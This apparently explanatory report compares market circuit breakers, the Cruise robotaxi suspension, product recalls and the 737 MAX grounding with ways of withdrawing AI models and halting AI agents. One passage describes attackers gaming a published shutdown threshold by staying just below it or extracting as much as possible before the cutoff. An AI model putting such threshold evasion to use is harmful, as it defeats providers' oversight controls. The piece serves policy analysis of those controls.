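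Supporters of circuit breakers say that a pause gives people time to check the news and find buyers. Critics predict a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices toward the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, shows how this can happen in a mathematical model. Prices in the model become more volatile as they approach the limit, and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without a circuit breaker.

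Trading halts have had mixed results in real markets. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when prices fell by 5 percent and closed the market for the rest of the day when they fell by 7 percent. On January 7, prices reached the first limit within minutes of the opening. They reached the second about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the system that evening, four days after it had started.

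In the United States, falling prices triggered the 7 percent pause on four days in March 2020, but the fall never reached the 13 percent threshold. The index closed below its level at the pause on three of those days and recovered some of the loss on the fourth. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market without harming it. But the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a pause. The gap between the two thresholds plausibly explains the different outcomes. When trading resumed in China, traders knew that a further fall of two points would end it for the day, while American traders had six points left before the next threshold.

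AI users could also rush to beat a limit. If a provider publishes the exact level of suspicious activity at which it will shut off a tool, attackers can stay just below it or extract as much as possible before the cutoff. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping the threshold private or by restricting the tool without a warning stage. But if the threshold is secret, honest customers can't plan for interruptions, and outsiders can't check whether the provider followed its own rule.

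### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software then made it pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on October 24, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said that on the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. It said it didn't receive the full recording until October 13, 11 days after the crash. Cruise disputed this, and lawyers it hired reported later that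 staff had meant to show the whole video but had internet trouble.

The DMV could act without going to court because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The department could also choose how much of that permission to withdraw. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, it asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. In October it ended driverless operation but let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a human safety driver. The company could therefore continue some development without exposing the public to its driverless cars.

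The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. The DMV set no end date for the suspension and said it would restore the permits only when Cruise had met its requirements. It never restored them, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

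### The cases compared

| Case | Who can order a stop | Evidence | Speed | How completely it works | What reopens service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medical recalls | The company, or the FDA where a statute allows | A violation; the danger determines the class | Varies by case | Depends on how far down the supply chain the recall goes | A product that meets the rules |
| Ordinary car recalls | The manufacturer or NHTSA | A safety defect or a breach of a safety standard | Notice to owners within 60 days | 61% fixed by the fifth quarter | Usually nothing, since cars stay in use |
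| Tesla's Autopilot recall | The manufacturer or NHTSA | Crashes linked to driver misuse | 28 months to the recall, then months to update | 98.8% updated, but the effect is in doubt | Nothing, since Autopilot stayed on |
| Vioxx | Merck withdrew it voluntarily | A placebo-controlled trial | Over 5 years after approval, a week after the result | Ended sales but could not undo earlier harm | Merck never brought it back |
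| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA in the United States, other regulators elsewhere | Similarities between two crashes | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | Stopped all US passenger flights | New software, training and checks on each plane |
| Circuit breakers | An automatic exchange rule | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Almost immediate | Stops trading in US shares | 15 minutes, or the next trading day |
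| Cruise | California's DMV | A crash and an incomplete account of it | 22 days | Stopped driverless service in one state | Meeting the DMV's requirements, which never happened |

In the table, suspensions stop nearly all activity soon after the order, while ordinary recalls miss a large share of the product even after a year. The level of proof required for a suspension varies. A precise measurement is enough to stop trading, but only because a mistaken 15-minute pause does little harm. The FAA waited for physical evidence before it grounded an airliner indefinitely.

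### Testing the comparison with AI

These industries have advantages that most AI providers and regulators lack. Each car has an identification number, and airlines know where every plane is. A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, then report on the recall's progress for eight quarters. Those reports make it possible to calculate that 61 percent of recalled cars get repaired. AI providers don't publish a comparable figure for how much unsafe use a withdrawal stops.

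Independent regulators also have powers that most AI regulators don't, but their record is uneven. The DMV acted against a reluctant company, the FAA acted after dozens of other countries had, and Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order. All of these companies had to report some safety problems to a regulator, so the cases can't show how much the regulators' powers or the reporting requirements contribute on their own.

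NHTSA oversaw all the car recalls under similar reporting rules, so comparing them partly tests whether regulation determines how many vehicles get fixed. Waymo updated every vehicle in its school-bus recall and Tesla updated nearly all of its cars, while ordinary recalls reached about six in ten. The cars and defects differed, but the method of delivery is the most likely reason for such a large gap. The reach of a withdrawal therefore seems to depend more on how much control a company keeps after a sale than on regulation. The same oversight did not make detection fast, since the Autopilot investigation took more than two years.

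The comparison with recalls doesn't hold for model weights that users have copied, because people can make new copies from any that remain. If users delete 99 percent of a million downloaded copies, 10,000 remain, and any one of them could be used to make a million more. A recall of a million cars with the same completion rate would also leave 10,000 dangerous cars, but that number could only fall.

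Returned products have no equivalent of a model's outputs, such as malware, which a user who obtained them before the model was withdrawn can still pass on. Patients who stopped taking Vioxx might still have had damaged hearts, but they couldn't pass the damage on to other people. Recalls therefore provide very little evidence about harm that spreads in this way.

Other industries also rarely face people who try to evade a withdrawal. An airline that flew a grounded plane would risk its operating certificate, and airport staff would notice, but a banned AI user can open another account in minutes. Account bans therefore could not match the near-total success of the 737 MAX grounding. The grounding is a better guide to withdrawing an entire hosted model, because a new account on that service would not restore access to it.

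A provider can stop a hosted model faster than anyone can stop a car or plane. It can refuse the next request without waiting for a vehicle to stop safely, whereas the Cruise car did part of its harm while pulling over. But the provider has to prepare in order to act that quickly. Anthropic took hours to cut off Fable 5, while a US exchange can halt trading almost at once because its rules and controls are ready in advance.

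An AI agent in the middle of a task is more like a plane in the air, because stopping it abruptly can do damage, such as leaving a company's records half changed. The FAA's rule for planes in flight is a reasonable starting point here. An operator could let the agent finish its current step, or restore the records to their earlier state, and then block it from starting another step. The rule would work poorly for an agent that is attacking another company's systems, because finishing the step could cause the harm the operator is trying to prevent.
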